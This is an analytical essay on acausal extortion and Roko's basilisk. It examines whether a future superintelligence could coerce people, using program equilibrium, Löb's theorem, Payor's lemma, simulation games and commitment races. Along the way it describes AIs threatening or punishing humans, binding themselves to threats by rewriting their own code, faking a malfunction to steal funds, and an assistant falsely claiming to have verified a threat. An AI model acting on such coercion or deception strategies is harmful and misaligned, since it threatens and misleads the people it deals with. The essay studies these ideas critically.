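People who take the threat seriously have a good objection to the argument that being unable to model the AI protects you. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, often makes moves you can't predict, but you can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than its queen. You can work this out from the rules of chess without being a great player. Similarly, you might have no idea how a superintelligence thinks and still expect it to want to exist. If it does, it would presumably want people to help create it.

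One answer is that chess is a poor comparison, because people have studied the game for centuries, its rules are exact, and anyone can watch Stockfish play. Decision theory, by contrast, is unsettled, and nobody has watched a superintelligence do anything. This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. Existing is useful for nearly any goal, so it seems reasonable to guess that an AI would favour its own existence.

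The chess example shows that people can predict some things about minds much more capable than their own, but not that they can predict the punishment, because a punishing AI and a bluffing AI have the same general aims. Both want to exist, would like your help, and would prefer not to waste resources.

Poker is a better comparison. Your opponent wants your money whether she has four aces or nothing, and she may bet the same amount either way, so knowing what she wants doesn't tell you whether she is bluffing. Over a long evening you could learn something from the hands she shows, but we have no record of whether superintelligences carry out their threats.

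The chess engine Stockfish protects its queen because that is normally the better move, whatever you believe about it, but punishing people is the better choice for an AI only if they can tell whether it would punish them. You therefore can't infer from the AI's aims that it will punish them without first assuming that they can tell, which is the point in dispute.

Suppose you learned that 90% of superintelligences punish people. You might decide to help, and you would be right about your own AI 90% of the time. But you would give the same help to the 10% that bluff, so the AIs that punish would gain nothing from you by doing it, and each would do better to stop. The model therefore requires the person's guess to be accurate under each policy separately, because someone who always guesses "punish" can be right very often even though their guess doesn't depend at all on the AI's actual policy.

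A more ambitious form of the objection holds that a person doesn't need to understand most of the AI's mind, because nearly all of it has no bearing on whether the AI punishes people who refused to help. The person only needs to follow a short argument that people who expect punishment will help, so an AI that wants to exist should punish those who don't. On this view, a human can follow the argument as well as a superintelligence can. If both follow it, they will reach the same conclusion, and the person's belief will match the AI's policy.

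One objection is that the AI could work through the argument, see that people would find it frightening, and then ignore it. Defenders of the threat reply that, on theories that treat both parties as running the same reasoning, the AI can't discard a sound conclusion. If the AI would be right to ignore the argument, then the argument was mistaken, and the human was wrong to accept it.

That seems right, but it helps the case for immunity. The short argument leaves out whether people can tell a real policy from a bluff, and a careful reasoner has to include it. If people can't tell, punishment is a waste, and both a careful person and a superintelligence considering the question would conclude this. The person would therefore expect no punishment. Someone who reaches the frightening conclusion from the same premises has made an error that the AI has no reason to repeat.

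Perhaps a person and an AI could reach matching conclusions more reliably, for instance by proving things about each other without detailed simulation. But the short argument about punishment isn't such a proof, even if the person finds it persuasive.

### Threateners who are easier to model

If people are safe because a superintelligence is too complicated for them to model, a simpler threatener might be more dangerous. In the LessWrong question *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a newcomer develops this worry. The newcomer accepts that a person lacks the computing power to bargain with a superintelligence, but then imagines an alien on another branch of the multiverse who isn't superintelligent and controls an AI that is.

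Suppose an alien has an AI simulate other branches, and you are in one of the simulations. The alien watches you and sees that you have thought of this possibility. It decides to have the AI make many copies of you and torture them unless you do what it wants. The AI predicts you, but you only have to predict the alien, not the AI, and the alien's mind might be no more complicated than your own.

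This arrangement makes it much easier for the alien to know about you, but it doesn't help you know about the alien. You could understand every thought such an alien might have and still not know whether this one would carry out its threat, just as you can know that a coin under a cup shows either heads or tails without knowing which.

You would also have to model the alien modelling you. The alien has a reason to carry out its threat only if it thinks you can tell whether it will. So to predict its policy, you need to know how it expects you to respond, which depends on what it thinks you know about it. Picturing an alien that thinks "I will torture her unless she obeys" isn't enough, because you chose that policy when you imagined it. You could just as easily have imagined an alien that was bluffing, or one that wanted you to do the opposite.

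On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens on some branch, so a defender of the scenario might reply that there may well be a branch with an alien who really has this policy. But you would believe this regardless of what any particular alien had decided. An alien considering dropping its policy would see that you would go on believing in punishing aliens anyway, so it would have no reason to keep punishing anyone.

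The reply that the target cannot model the threatener is less effective when the threatener is human, because people routinely model other people modelling them. A shopkeeper threatened by a gang knows that the gang expects her to be afraid, and the gang knows that she knows it. They can do this without superhuman intelligence because they share a human nature and have a good deal of evidence about each other.

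Suppose the head of an AI company has a long record of ruining people who cross him, and an employee is deciding whether to testify against him. He hasn't threatened her and may not know she is considering it, but she suspects he will one day control a very powerful AI and use it to settle old scores. If he had been forgiving, she would have seen a different record and felt freer to testify. Her conduct therefore depends on his character, which will also influence what he does with the AI.

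Her guess needn't be very good for this to matter. It is difficult to predict what a person will do when they have something to lose, as Park and colleagues found with games for money, but a man's past acts of revenge are fairly direct evidence about his future ones. If he gives up little by taking revenge, even a rather unreliable impression of his character could make revenge worthwhile for him.

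She isn't immune, then, and she would be unwise to rely on Yudkowsky's argument. Her situation is also quite different from Roko's, because the man is alive and his own behaviour has given her evidence of what he might do. He doesn't need to send her a message because he already has a reputation. This is mostly ordinary intimidation with a more powerful weapon, and it looks acausal only because he hasn't made an explicit threat.

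A human who will be born in 2100 is more like the alien. You know a lot about people in general, and you might estimate quite well how many would take revenge on someone long dead, or on a copy of that person. But like the 90% figure for superintelligences, this estimate describes the group, and you would act the same way whether or not this particular human would take revenge.

A simple mind doesn't make a threatener dangerous unless the target also has evidence about that particular mind. The target may have plenty of evidence about someone they know, but they have about as little evidence about an unknown alien or a person in the distant future as they have about a superintelligence.

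The protection may not last. One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried" about what happens after people develop AI, when the argument for this would no longer apply. A person who is safe because she can't tell a real policy from a bluff could then ask her own AI to examine a possible threatener, and an AI that can inspect another's code might be able to tell. The commenter doubted that anyone would soon solve the philosophical problems involved without help from a superintelligence.

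## Can a proof about the other agent replace a simulation of it?

The most direct way to predict what another agent will do is to run a copy of it, but this fails when both agents try it. If programs A and B are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and each decides by running the other, A starts a copy of B, that copy starts a copy of A, and so on. Each program waits for the one inside it, so none ever returns an answer, however fast the computer is.

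A time limit doesn't fix this. Say A runs B for a million steps and then stops. If B does the same with A, B needs a million steps for its own simulation and a few more to act on the result, so A always stops just before B finishes. The outcome then depends on what A does when it reaches its limit. If it defects, both programs defect, but if it cooperates, anyone can exploit it with a program that counts to two million and then defects.

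In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, complains that stories about acausal trade usually rely on nested simulations of this kind, in which humanity simulates an alien civilisation that is simulating humanity. Critch argues that the two sides could reach agreement with much less computation by writing out arguments or formal proofs about each other.

If Critch is right that a proof can replace a simulation, part of the case for immunity looks weaker. The planet-sized brain in Raemon's argument was for running simulations, and a person who could use a page of reasoning instead wouldn't need one. One anxious reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion* noticed this and said Critch's post, which he wrote partly to comfort people, made the subject "a bit more scary".

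### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would do better by submitting a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. They then get $10 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1, so the original pair is a program equilibrium.

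This interaction is entirely causal. The players hand over their programs, and the program one player hands over causes the other's to cooperate or defect. A causal decision theorist could therefore take part. Access to the code is what makes cooperation possible in a one-shot game.

Tennenholtz's program defects if the other program differs from it by even an extra space or a renamed variable. Critch (2016) calls this test for equality a fragile condition. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many entrants used a looser test, cooperating if they found a piece of text that would, by itself, mean "I will cooperate with you". He doubts that this makes sense if you think hard about it, but suggests that such tricks can be better than nothing when a program can't do much computation.

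Caspar Oesterheld, Filan's guest, found a way for programs to simulate each other without the regress. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies whatever the opponent does. If ε is 5% and the program plays against itself, each copy has a 5% chance of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain stops after 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates, the one simulating it copies that, and so on up the chain until both real players cooperate.

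A cheat gets very little from the program. An opponent that always defects averages $1.70, because it gets $15 the 5% of the time that the program cooperates outright and $1 otherwise. An opponent that cooperates 90% of the time averages about $9.51, and one that always cooperates gets $10. With these payoffs, always cooperating is the best reply whenever ε is below 50%.

An AI system built on a language model might have trouble following even this simple procedure. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) asked models to make choices with set probabilities, and none did so reliably without a randomisation tool. A random number generator could fix this, but Oesterheld's program also has to run its opponent, which a person can't do when the opponent is a superintelligence.

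### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A program called FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, instead of running the opponent. If it finds a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proof is easy to find when the opponent always cooperates. If the proof system never proves anything false, no such proof exists for a program that always defects, so FairBot never cooperates with one.

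FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is less obvious. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally possible. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question.

Some notation is needed to state it. Fix a system for proving things, such as ordinary arithmetic. Write ⊢ P to mean that the system proves P. Write □P for the statement, expressed within the system, that P has a proof. Löb's theorem is then:

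If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. A consistent system can therefore prove that implication only for statements it can already prove, though you might expect it to do so for every statement. A system that could do so for every statement could prove everything, including that 0 = 1.

Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P had a proof, each FairBot would have a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate itself. This follows from the two programs, so the system proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem it also proves P, so both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. This avoids the regress because a proof is finite even when the programs it describes refer to each other.

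The two programs don't need to have the same code, since the argument uses only what each does when it finds a proof. LaVictoire, Christiano, Herreshoff and colleagues (2014) showed that such programs reach mutual cooperation as an equilibrium without being identical or coordinating beforehand.

FairBot as described could search forever when there is no proof to find. A real program has to stop somewhere, say after checking every proof of up to *k* characters, and Löb's theorem doesn't guarantee that the proof it promises is short enough. Critch closed this gap in 2016 with a version for agents that have limited computing power. Write □[*n*]P for "P has a proof of at most *n* characters", and let P(*k*) be a statement about programs with limit *k*. The bounded theorem is roughly:

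If ⊢ □[*f*(*k*)]P(*k*) → P(*k*) for all large *k*, then ⊢ P(*k*) for all large *k*.

The limit *f*(*k*) has to grow fast enough as *k* grows. Two FairBots with high enough limits then find their proof and cooperate. A FairBot also stops searching if it fails to find a proof.

The proof search can still take far too long. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1699 strings of 1,000 characters, so a FairBot that tried them one by one would never finish in practice.

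### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter route to the same kind of cooperation. Critch explains it with a group of people in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023). Let *x* be "everyone in the group cooperates". The lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*.

The part in brackets means that if there is a proof that the group cooperates, then it cooperates. Critch calls such a group trustworthy. The lemma is therefore that if a group cooperates whenever it is provably trustworthy, then it cooperates.

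The derivation uses two rules. First, if the system proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable. Second, if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then B is provable.

| Step | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. | True by logic alone |
| 2 | □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy. | Step 1 and both rules |
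| 3 | □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | If the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates. | The assumption |
| 4 | □*x* → *x* | The group is trustworthy. | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□*x* → *x*) | The group is provably trustworthy. | Step 4 and the first rule |
| 6 | *x* | The group cooperates. | Steps 3 and 5 |

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies the lemma to a group of three programs and estimates that the resulting proofs are roughly three times as efficient as proofs using Löb's theorem.

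Critch takes these six lines to show that two parties can reason about each other's reasoning without an infinite regress. In *Acausal normalcy* he suggests that distant civilisations could agree this way, though he expects them to settle on shared norms more than on individual deals. A reviewer of the post agreed that abstract reasoning matters more than literal simulation in acausal trade, but was "very much unconvinced" that Löb's theorem or Payor's lemma is the right model of it. They objected that searching for proofs is intractable and that nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

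The first half of this objection seems less serious to me than the second half would seem to a critic of formal methods. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and an agent that knows Payor's lemma doesn't have to search blindly.

 The second half is harder to answer, because FairBot is a few lines long and real agents aren't.

### What the proofs need as premises

The same construction can produce a threat. Suppose the target's program helps the AI if it can prove that the AI has a policy of punishing refusal, and the AI's program adopts this policy if it can prove that the target will help. Let P be "the target helps and the AI has the policy". A proof of P would make the target help and the AI adopt the policy, so the proof system proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it then proves P. The AI gets help without having to punish anyone or run a simulation.

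This result depends on the target's program as much as on the AI's. If the target's program never helps, the AI can't prove that it will, so the AI doesn't adopt the policy. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone should submit a program that gives in.

It also depends on each side having the other's program. The step □P → P comes from reading both programs and seeing what each does when it finds a proof. A person in 2026 doesn't have the AI's program to read. She can make one up and prove things about it, but even a flawless proof will only be about the AI she made up.

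One verified fact about the AI would be enough, such as that it adopts the policy whenever it can prove that she will help, so she wouldn't need its full code. But somebody has to verify that fact by examining the AI or whatever will determine its behaviour. General reasoning about superintelligence can't replace this step. A superintelligence that never punishes anybody is easy to describe, so there can't be a valid proof that all of them do. Any proof that the real AI punishes people has to use information about that particular AI.

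Assigning the premise a probability doesn't help either. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the AI has the program she imagined, the proof gives her reason to think the conclusion is at least 5% likely. That might frighten her into helping, but it would do so whether or not the AI had the policy.

The AI has a smaller version of the same problem. It can't find a line of code in a person's brain that makes her help when she finds a proof, and Park and colleagues' simulations were poor at predicting what people do with real money. The AI could use a statistical estimate of her behaviour instead, but that would be an ordinary prediction, with no guarantee from Löb's theorem.

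### Is similarity enough?

Agents that reason alike can sometimes do without each other's code. *Acausal Trade* describes a game for 20 players that Douglas Hofstadter used to illustrate this. Each player may ask for a billion dollars, but gets it only if nobody else asks. The players can't communicate, and each expects the others to reason in the same way, so the best rule is for each to ask with a probability of one in 20. This gives about a 38% chance that exactly one of them asks. If they all definitely asked or all definitely didn't, nobody would get the money.

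Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Humans do acausal coordination all the time*, suggests that virtues such as honesty work partly like this, because my choosing to be honest goes along with yours. He says the correlation is missing when someone decides whether to pay extra tax voluntarily. Almost nobody does, so that person can't think of a large group whose choices are connected to theirs.

A person and a future AI might have something in common, since language models learn from human writing and a later AI may well have read the same posts about Roko's basilisk as the people it is supposed to threaten. The person and the AI still face different choices, but both could use the same procedure to work out what a threatener should do and what a target should do. The person's answers would then be some evidence about the AI's.

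But people disagree about this question. Even LessWrong's readers were split over Roko's argument, and philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. You can hardly infer a superintelligence's answer from your own if you can't infer your neighbour's.

Training can also push an AI's views on decision theory in unexpected directions. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment in which training the language model Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against a twin made it more sympathetic to causal decision theory, even in abstract discussion. This is surprising because such training seems like a good way to teach a model that its choices are correlated with its twin's. The result is early and comes from one model, but it makes it harder to assume that an AI will share a person's view of acausal reasoning just because it learned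 from people's writing.

The accuracy threshold from the previous section can be very low, so even a weak resemblance could matter in principle. But the two would have to resemble each other in how they handle threats, and that resemblance would have to make the person more likely to help an AI that really punishes than one that doesn't. Speaking the same language and knowing the same arguments don't establish that.

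### Who could come to have the premises?

An AI's builders are the most obvious candidates for proving what it would do, because they have its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. In one sense, the weights are the AI's complete program. But they contain no readable line such as "punish those who refused", and nobody knows how to prove what a large language model would do to people who defied it.

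Builders can test a model instead. MATS, a research and training programme in AI safety, lists work on a method that forecasts a model's behaviour in new situations from five to ten calibration scenarios. Its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in behaviour on average (R² = 0.51), and for 70% at best. These results are far from a proof, but they give builders information about a real system that would have been different if the system had been different, and someone who imagines a future AI has no comparable information.

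Even so, tests might not expose a bluff. An AI that wants people to fear it has a reason to look vengeful during testing, whether or not it would take revenge later. Builders are also hard to threaten, because they can retrain or delete the model. By the time they can test the AI, it already exists and they can observe its behavior, so any threat it makes to them is ordinary rather than acausal.

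People who have help from advanced AI are a harder case, and the commenter who told Raemon that immunity may end once such AI exists was worried about them. An AI assistant might one day be able to inspect the weights of another AI on Earth, but it would have no weights to examine if the threatener were an alien or an AI that doesn't exist yet. An estimate of how many such minds punish people wouldn't link the conduct of the assistant's user to any particular mind's policy.

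An assistant might do better if sufficiently capable reasoners all reach the same conclusion about whether to carry out threats. It could work out that conclusion for its user, and her conduct would then be linked to the policies of minds she could never observe. This would require no signal between them, just as two calculators on different continents show the same square root of 2 because the answer doesn't depend on where it is calculated. Nobody has shown that such a shared conclusion exists, and different starting points or training may lead capable AIs to different ones. But the possibility is reason enough not to assume that people's present immunity to acausal threats is permanent.

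Losing this immunity later wouldn't expose people to punishment for what they do now. Someone who ignores Roko's basilisk in 2026 has no assistant that can check the AI's policy. If she gets one in 2040, it can change what she does from then on, but her earlier conduct still won't have depended on the AI's policy, so an AI would gain nothing by punishing her for it. She would also have to trust the assistant, because one trying to make her give in could falsely tell her that it had verified a threat.

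AI systems that face one another are the most likely to meet the conditions, since they might have access to each other's weights or know that they are copies of the same model. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Tim Chan, 2025) treats prediction as a separate ability to evaluate, in situations where agents have partly conflicting interests and influence each other without communicating. In a comment on related research, Chan says that some recent models reason about superrationality and acausal decision theories in such games, and that this seems to help them at least avoid defecting against identical copies.

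A model that assumes different models reason as it does may cooperate with one that defects, and Chan cites some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. With the payoffs used here, the cooperating model would get nothing and the defector would get $15. Chan concludes that acausal cooperation between different models requires both an inclination to cooperate and further abilities, possibly quite advanced.

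Current models aren't even reliably inclined to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Models may cooperate more when they know the other player is similar. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* refers to a preprint whose title reports that "similarity signals can induce cooperation" between language models. That would fit Chan's remark about identical copies, but it wouldn't show that one model can prove what another will do.

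Advanced AIs might avoid the difficulty of proving things about neural networks by handing a decision to a short program that both sides can read, as Tennenholtz's players do. An AI that wanted others to believe its threats would have good reason to write such a program. It could show the program to other AIs and to people alive at the time, but not to anyone who lived before it.

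## What happens when only the AI can predict the other side?

A later AI will probably know far more about the people of 2026 than they can know about it. When one side can predict the other in a situation involving threats, the predictable side sometimes does better, unlike in poker, where a player who can see your cards has an advantage.

### A game that the better predictor loses

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Two strangers might well both write 5.

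Now suppose that one player is a human and the other is an updateless AI that can simulate her completely. She doesn't know how the AI works, but she has heard that it predicts people very well. If she writes 9, she reasons, the AI will foresee this and write 1, because 1 earns it a dollar and anything higher earns it nothing. So she writes 9, the AI writes 1, and she gets nine times as much as it does. (She stops at 9 because against a 10 the AI would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.)

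If the AI couldn't predict her, writing 9 would be a gamble, because the AI might write 5. Since it can predict her, she doesn't face that risk. Soares and Fallenstein find this result uncomfortable, and compare her position to having an "epistemic high ground" or a "first mover advantage".

She does have to be right that the AI will make its best reply. Suppose it does so with probability *s*, and otherwise writes 5 whatever she does. Writing 9 then earns her 9*s* dollars on average, while writing 5 earns her $5 either way. Writing 9 is better only if *s* is above five-ninths, or about 56%.

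An AI would therefore like humans to expect it to be stubborn. But being stubborn only helps if humans expect it because the AI really is stubborn. If this woman would write 9 whatever the AI was like, a stubborn AI gets nothing from her and a flexible one gets a dollar. Punishment had the same problem, because an AI has no reason to follow through when its target can't tell a real policy from a bluff.

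### When does simulation help, and whom?

Slepnev's game is only one example, and its payoffs favor the human. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies the general case in which only one player can simulate the other. That player can give up a fixed amount of its payoff to run the simulation and learn exactly what the other will do. The simulated player can't react to being simulated.

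In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble could have the AI fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox first, and trust it only if it cooperates there. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

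| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI steals |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Bobble would gain by stealing from anyone who trusted it, so Alice walks out and nobody makes any money. The last row adds an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Alice simulates Bobble five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly, and Bobble steals 7% of the time. Stealing earns Bobble $150,000 in the one case in six where Alice doesn't check, which averages $25,000, the same as cooperating. Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 when Bobble would steal, which also averages $7,000, so she does equally well either way. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

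When simulation gets cheaper, Alice simulates just as often, but Bobble steals less. At a price of $1,000, she would still check five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent, and Bobble would steal only 1% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when distrust of the simulated player is the only thing preventing cooperation, cheap enough simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks out, can still remain.

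Bobble benefits from being simulated because it has no other way to make a believable promise. In some games, though, a simulated player can use its predictability against the simulator. The next table shows one such game, with the predictor's payoff first.

| | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Predictor chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

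If neither player can simulate the other, the other player chooses left, which gives it more whether the predictor chooses up or down. The predictor expects this and chooses down, so it gets 2 and the other player gets 1. But if the predictor is going to simulate the other player before choosing, the other player can choose right. The predictor's best reply is then up, so it gets 1 and the other player gets 2. This can happen even when simulating is free and voluntary. If the predictor chose up without simulating, the other player would switch to left and the predictor would get nothing.

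Kovařík and colleagues also consider a simulator that is paid to simulate the other player. It always does so, which makes the simulated player a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits first and lets the other respond. A later AI dealing with the people of 2026 would be close to this case, since in learning history it would find out what most of them did.

Leading isn't always an advantage. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator, just as a poker player benefits from seeing your cards at your expense. Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. Suppose two people could start a business worth 100 to each of them, and one would then keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. Her partner could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail, so he leaves the account alone and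 the business goes ahead. If he could easily simulate her choosing the password, he would rob her. She would foresee this and refuse to start the business, and each would miss out on the 100.

### What if the predicted player tosses a coin?

These results assume that the simulator learns the other player's exact action, even if that player chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its simulator learns only the probability of each action, so it could find out that someone was going to decide by tossing a coin but not how the coin would land.

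This is enough to destroy cooperation in a simple trust game. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will either cooperate, which earns each of them $20,000, or steal all of it. Simulating the robot costs her $2,000. Bob would do better with a robot that cooperates 99% of the time than with one that always cooperates, and Alice would still trust it. He can lower the rate to 85%, where her expected profit just covers the cost of the simulation. He can even lower it to 83.3%, because once she has simulated the robot she can't recover that cost, and she will trust any robot that doesn't lose her money on average. But at 83.3% she has no expected profit left to cover the simulation, so she doesn't run it. Bob then has no reason to send a cooperative robot, so Alice doesn't lend him the money.

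The 2024 paper extends this negative result to every game in which the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. Simulation can still help when the simulator has more options. Suppose Alice can also trust the robot partially, without the robot knowing. Partial trust earns Alice and Bob $10,000 each if the robot cooperates, and loses Alice only $25,000 if it steals. Bob doesn't want Alice to switch from full trust to partial trust, which she will do if the robot's rate of cooperation falls below about 88.2%, so he usually keeps the rate at that level. In equilibrium, Alice makes about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Random choice also solves the password problem, because a simulation can't reveal a password that a random number generator hasn't picked yet.

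For threats, this means that the predicted player can have the advantage of moving first without following a fixed rule. In the earlier example, a gang demands $100 from a shopkeeper. Suppose that breaking her window takes $20 worth of effort, and that the gang knows she pays 10% of the time. Each threat then brings in $10 and uses up $18 of effort on average. The gang does better to leave her alone, even though it can't predict what she would do on any particular Friday.

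### A threatener that answers its target's policy

Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail problem again involves a share-trading AI and a researcher who can predict it perfectly. This time she has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. After she releases it, the AI has a day to stop it by sending her $100 million. She will release the virus only if she is confident that the AI will pay.

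An AI that follows causal decision theory pays, because once the virus is released, losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI were the sort that refuses, she would foresee that too and wouldn't release it. So the AI's policy determines whether she blackmails it, even though she has all the predictive power. She releases the virus before the AI pays, but her decision is a response to what she predicts the AI will do. In that sense the AI moves first, but an AI that follows causal decision theory doesn't use this advantage.

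A person who lives before the AI also moves first in the ordinary sense, because she has already acted by the time the AI can decide anything. If she is so frightened that she gives her savings to an AI company, she has made a bad first move, but the AI's policy didn't cause it.

Kovařík and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023. In games such as Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, one equilibrium favours each player and a third is worse for both. They put the Threat Game, a standard model of threats, in the same family. If somebody pays one player to simulate the other, the only equilibrium left is the one that the simulated player prefers. Even the simulator can benefit from this, if the two would otherwise have ended up in the equilibrium that is worse for both.

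In the 2023 model, a simulator always makes its best reply to what it learns, so it never carries out a threat that it has no reason to carry out when the time comes. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits their results. For acausal threats, it comes close to assuming the answer, because the worry is that an AI might bind itself to punish people even when it loses by doing so, like the stubborn player who always writes 5. The theorems therefore give some reason to think that a flexible predictor would be bad at extortion, but they don't show that the AI will be flexible.

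### Commitment races

The best argument that it might not be comes from *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their options. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

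When two such agents meet, each wants to commit before the other does. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can only swerve or crash. But if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

Which agent is "first" here depends on what each knows about the other when it chooses, not on clock time, because an agent will give way to any commitment it already knows about. Thinking about the other side is therefore dangerous, since an agent might discover that the other has committed and give in. Kokotajlo argues that this pushes agents to commit before they have thought enough. Becoming updateless is an extreme case, because it is like making a whole set of commitments at once.

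In his main example, two AIs each decide early on to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair division. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. The formulas often agree, but not always. Suppose the AIs have 100 units of energy to divide and the second can use at most 50. Nash's formula gives them 50 each, while the other gives the first AI about 67 and the second about 33. If the first AI asks for 67 in good faith, the second might regard this as bullying, and both would be locked into a war that neither wanted.

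Kokotajlo argues that even an AI clever enough to be dangerous might not foresee this problem, because the incentive is to commit early, when the AI is less wise than it will be later. He also expects AIs to make commitments more easily than people do, because an AI may be able to bind itself by altering its own code. Threats are fairly rare among people today, but an AI may be harder to retaliate against and may have less of a reputation to lose. He isn't certain that the problem is big, and he doesn't say that disaster is the default outcome.

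In Slepnev's game, the human wins because the AI looks at her number before deciding. An AI that foresaw that it could lose this way would have a reason to decide before looking, which seriously challenges the game's reassuring conclusion.

### Could superintelligent AIs solve the problem?

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that an agent need not rush to choose a sensible commitment. On this view, it only has to finish before it simulates the other side, and before it has used so much computing power on the decision that nobody else can simulate it.

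Both sides would then commit without knowing what the other had committed to, which could still lead to a crash. The post's solution is to make the punishments proportionate. Suppose two AIs are dividing a pie, and each commits to taking 51%. Each will destroy whatever the other has above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They start with 50% each and cut each other to 49%. Each is now two points short, so each destroys another point of the other's share, and so on until both have 47%. They have wasted 6% of the pie, a small loss compared with a war.

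The size of the overlap matters because, under these rules, two AIs that each claimed 60% would get only 20% each, and two that each claimed two-thirds would destroy the whole pie. So the method depends on both sides having similar ideas of what is fair. According to the post, superintelligent AIs should guess each other's claims well. That may be right, but Kokotajlo's two AIs had each adopted a respectable idea of fairness and still ended up at war.

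The post's writer soon became less confident. Three days before the last update, the writer still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but worried that an AI might accidentally imagine the other side too accurately before it had committed. The update then described a "potentially fatal flaw". Some agents might be too simple to negotiate with, like a rock with an ultimatum painted on it. A sensible AI might make an exception and give in to such an agent, as long as the agent hadn't made itself that simple because it foresaw the exception. This exception can't encourage anyone to become that simple on purpose, but it still lets an agent that commits thoughtlessly win, so the race to commit may start again.

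A commenter replied that refusing the rock punishes whoever decided to become one. If enough schemers turned themselves into rocks, others would grow suspicious of all rocks, and the trick would stop working. The writer thought this account might be better than the original one but was still unsure whether such races end fairly. After this discussion, "easily" in the title looks too strong, though nobody has shown that advanced AIs can't solve the problem.

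### Could a person today take part in a commitment race?

People are bad at binding themselves. When Kokotajlo first learned about updateless reasoning, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything. Someone could still bind herself by signing a contract or putting money in a trust, and a later AI could learn of it from the records. But she would be committing herself without being able to see the AI's own commitments.

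This also means she can't lose the race in the usual way. In Chicken, a driver swerves because she sees the other driver throw his steering wheel out of the window. A person in 2026 can't see what an AI in 2040 has committed to, so the AI can't make her give in by committing. In Kokotajlo's argument, agents hurry to commit because others may be learning about them. People who died or made their decisions before the AI existed give it no such reason to hurry.

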